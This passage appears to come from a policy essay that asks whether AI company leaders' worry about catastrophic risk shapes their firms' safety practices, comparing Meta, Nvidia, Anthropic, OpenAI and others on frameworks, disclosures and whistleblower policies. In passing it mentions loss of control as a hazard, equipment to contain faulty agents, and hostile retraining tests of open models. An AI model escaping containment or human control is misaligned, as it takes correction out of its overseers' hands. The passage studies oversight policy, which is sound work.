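It is also unclear whether leaders' worry makes their firms more cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most capable models, so their leaders have seen more alarming test results than Zuckerberg has. Those results could have both worried the leaders and forced their firms to take more precautions, even if the worry itself had no effect. Meta's models are weaker, particularly at hacking, and may need fewer precautions. A fair comparison would require models of similar ability, of which there are few.

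Legal duties hide part of any effect that leaders' views have. California requires Meta to publish a framework and report critical incidents whatever Zuckerberg thinks, so its conduct resembles its rivals' more than it otherwise might. The remaining differences are mostly in things no law requires. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each filed a detailed safety report under a voluntary G7 scheme, while Meta, xAI and Mistral have not. Anthropic and OpenAI have published their whistleblower policies. Meta has published only a summary of its policy, and reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

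A natural experiment in which a company changed only its leader would help. Huang stepped down in November 2026 amid a controversy unrelated to catastrophic risk, but returned on 23 November, after a couple of weeks, too soon for anyone to change Nvidia's policies. Meta is closer to such an experiment. LeCun left, Wang took charge of its models, and Meta then added loss of control to its framework. The institute's reviewers noticed the change in attitude. However, California's law came into force during the same period, so either the new leadership or the law could explain the change.

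Leaders' views do seem to predict which dangers a company prepares for. Huang sees AI failures as product faults, and Nvidia sells equipment to contain faulty agents but leaves loss of control off its list of hazards. Zuckerberg most fears concentrated power, and Meta has resumed publishing weights. Views also predict fairly well whether a company will accept limits it cannot lift by itself, although OpenAI and Google show that companies with worried leaders may fight such limits too. Leaders' views predict very little about whether a company will stop when its competitors do not.

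A better test would compare similar open models. Meta and Nvidia could test Muse Spark Open and Nemotron 4 with the kind of hostile retraining that OpenAI tried on gpt-oss, and publish the results. If they do this and act on any bad results, their leaders' views matter less than the hypothesis implies.
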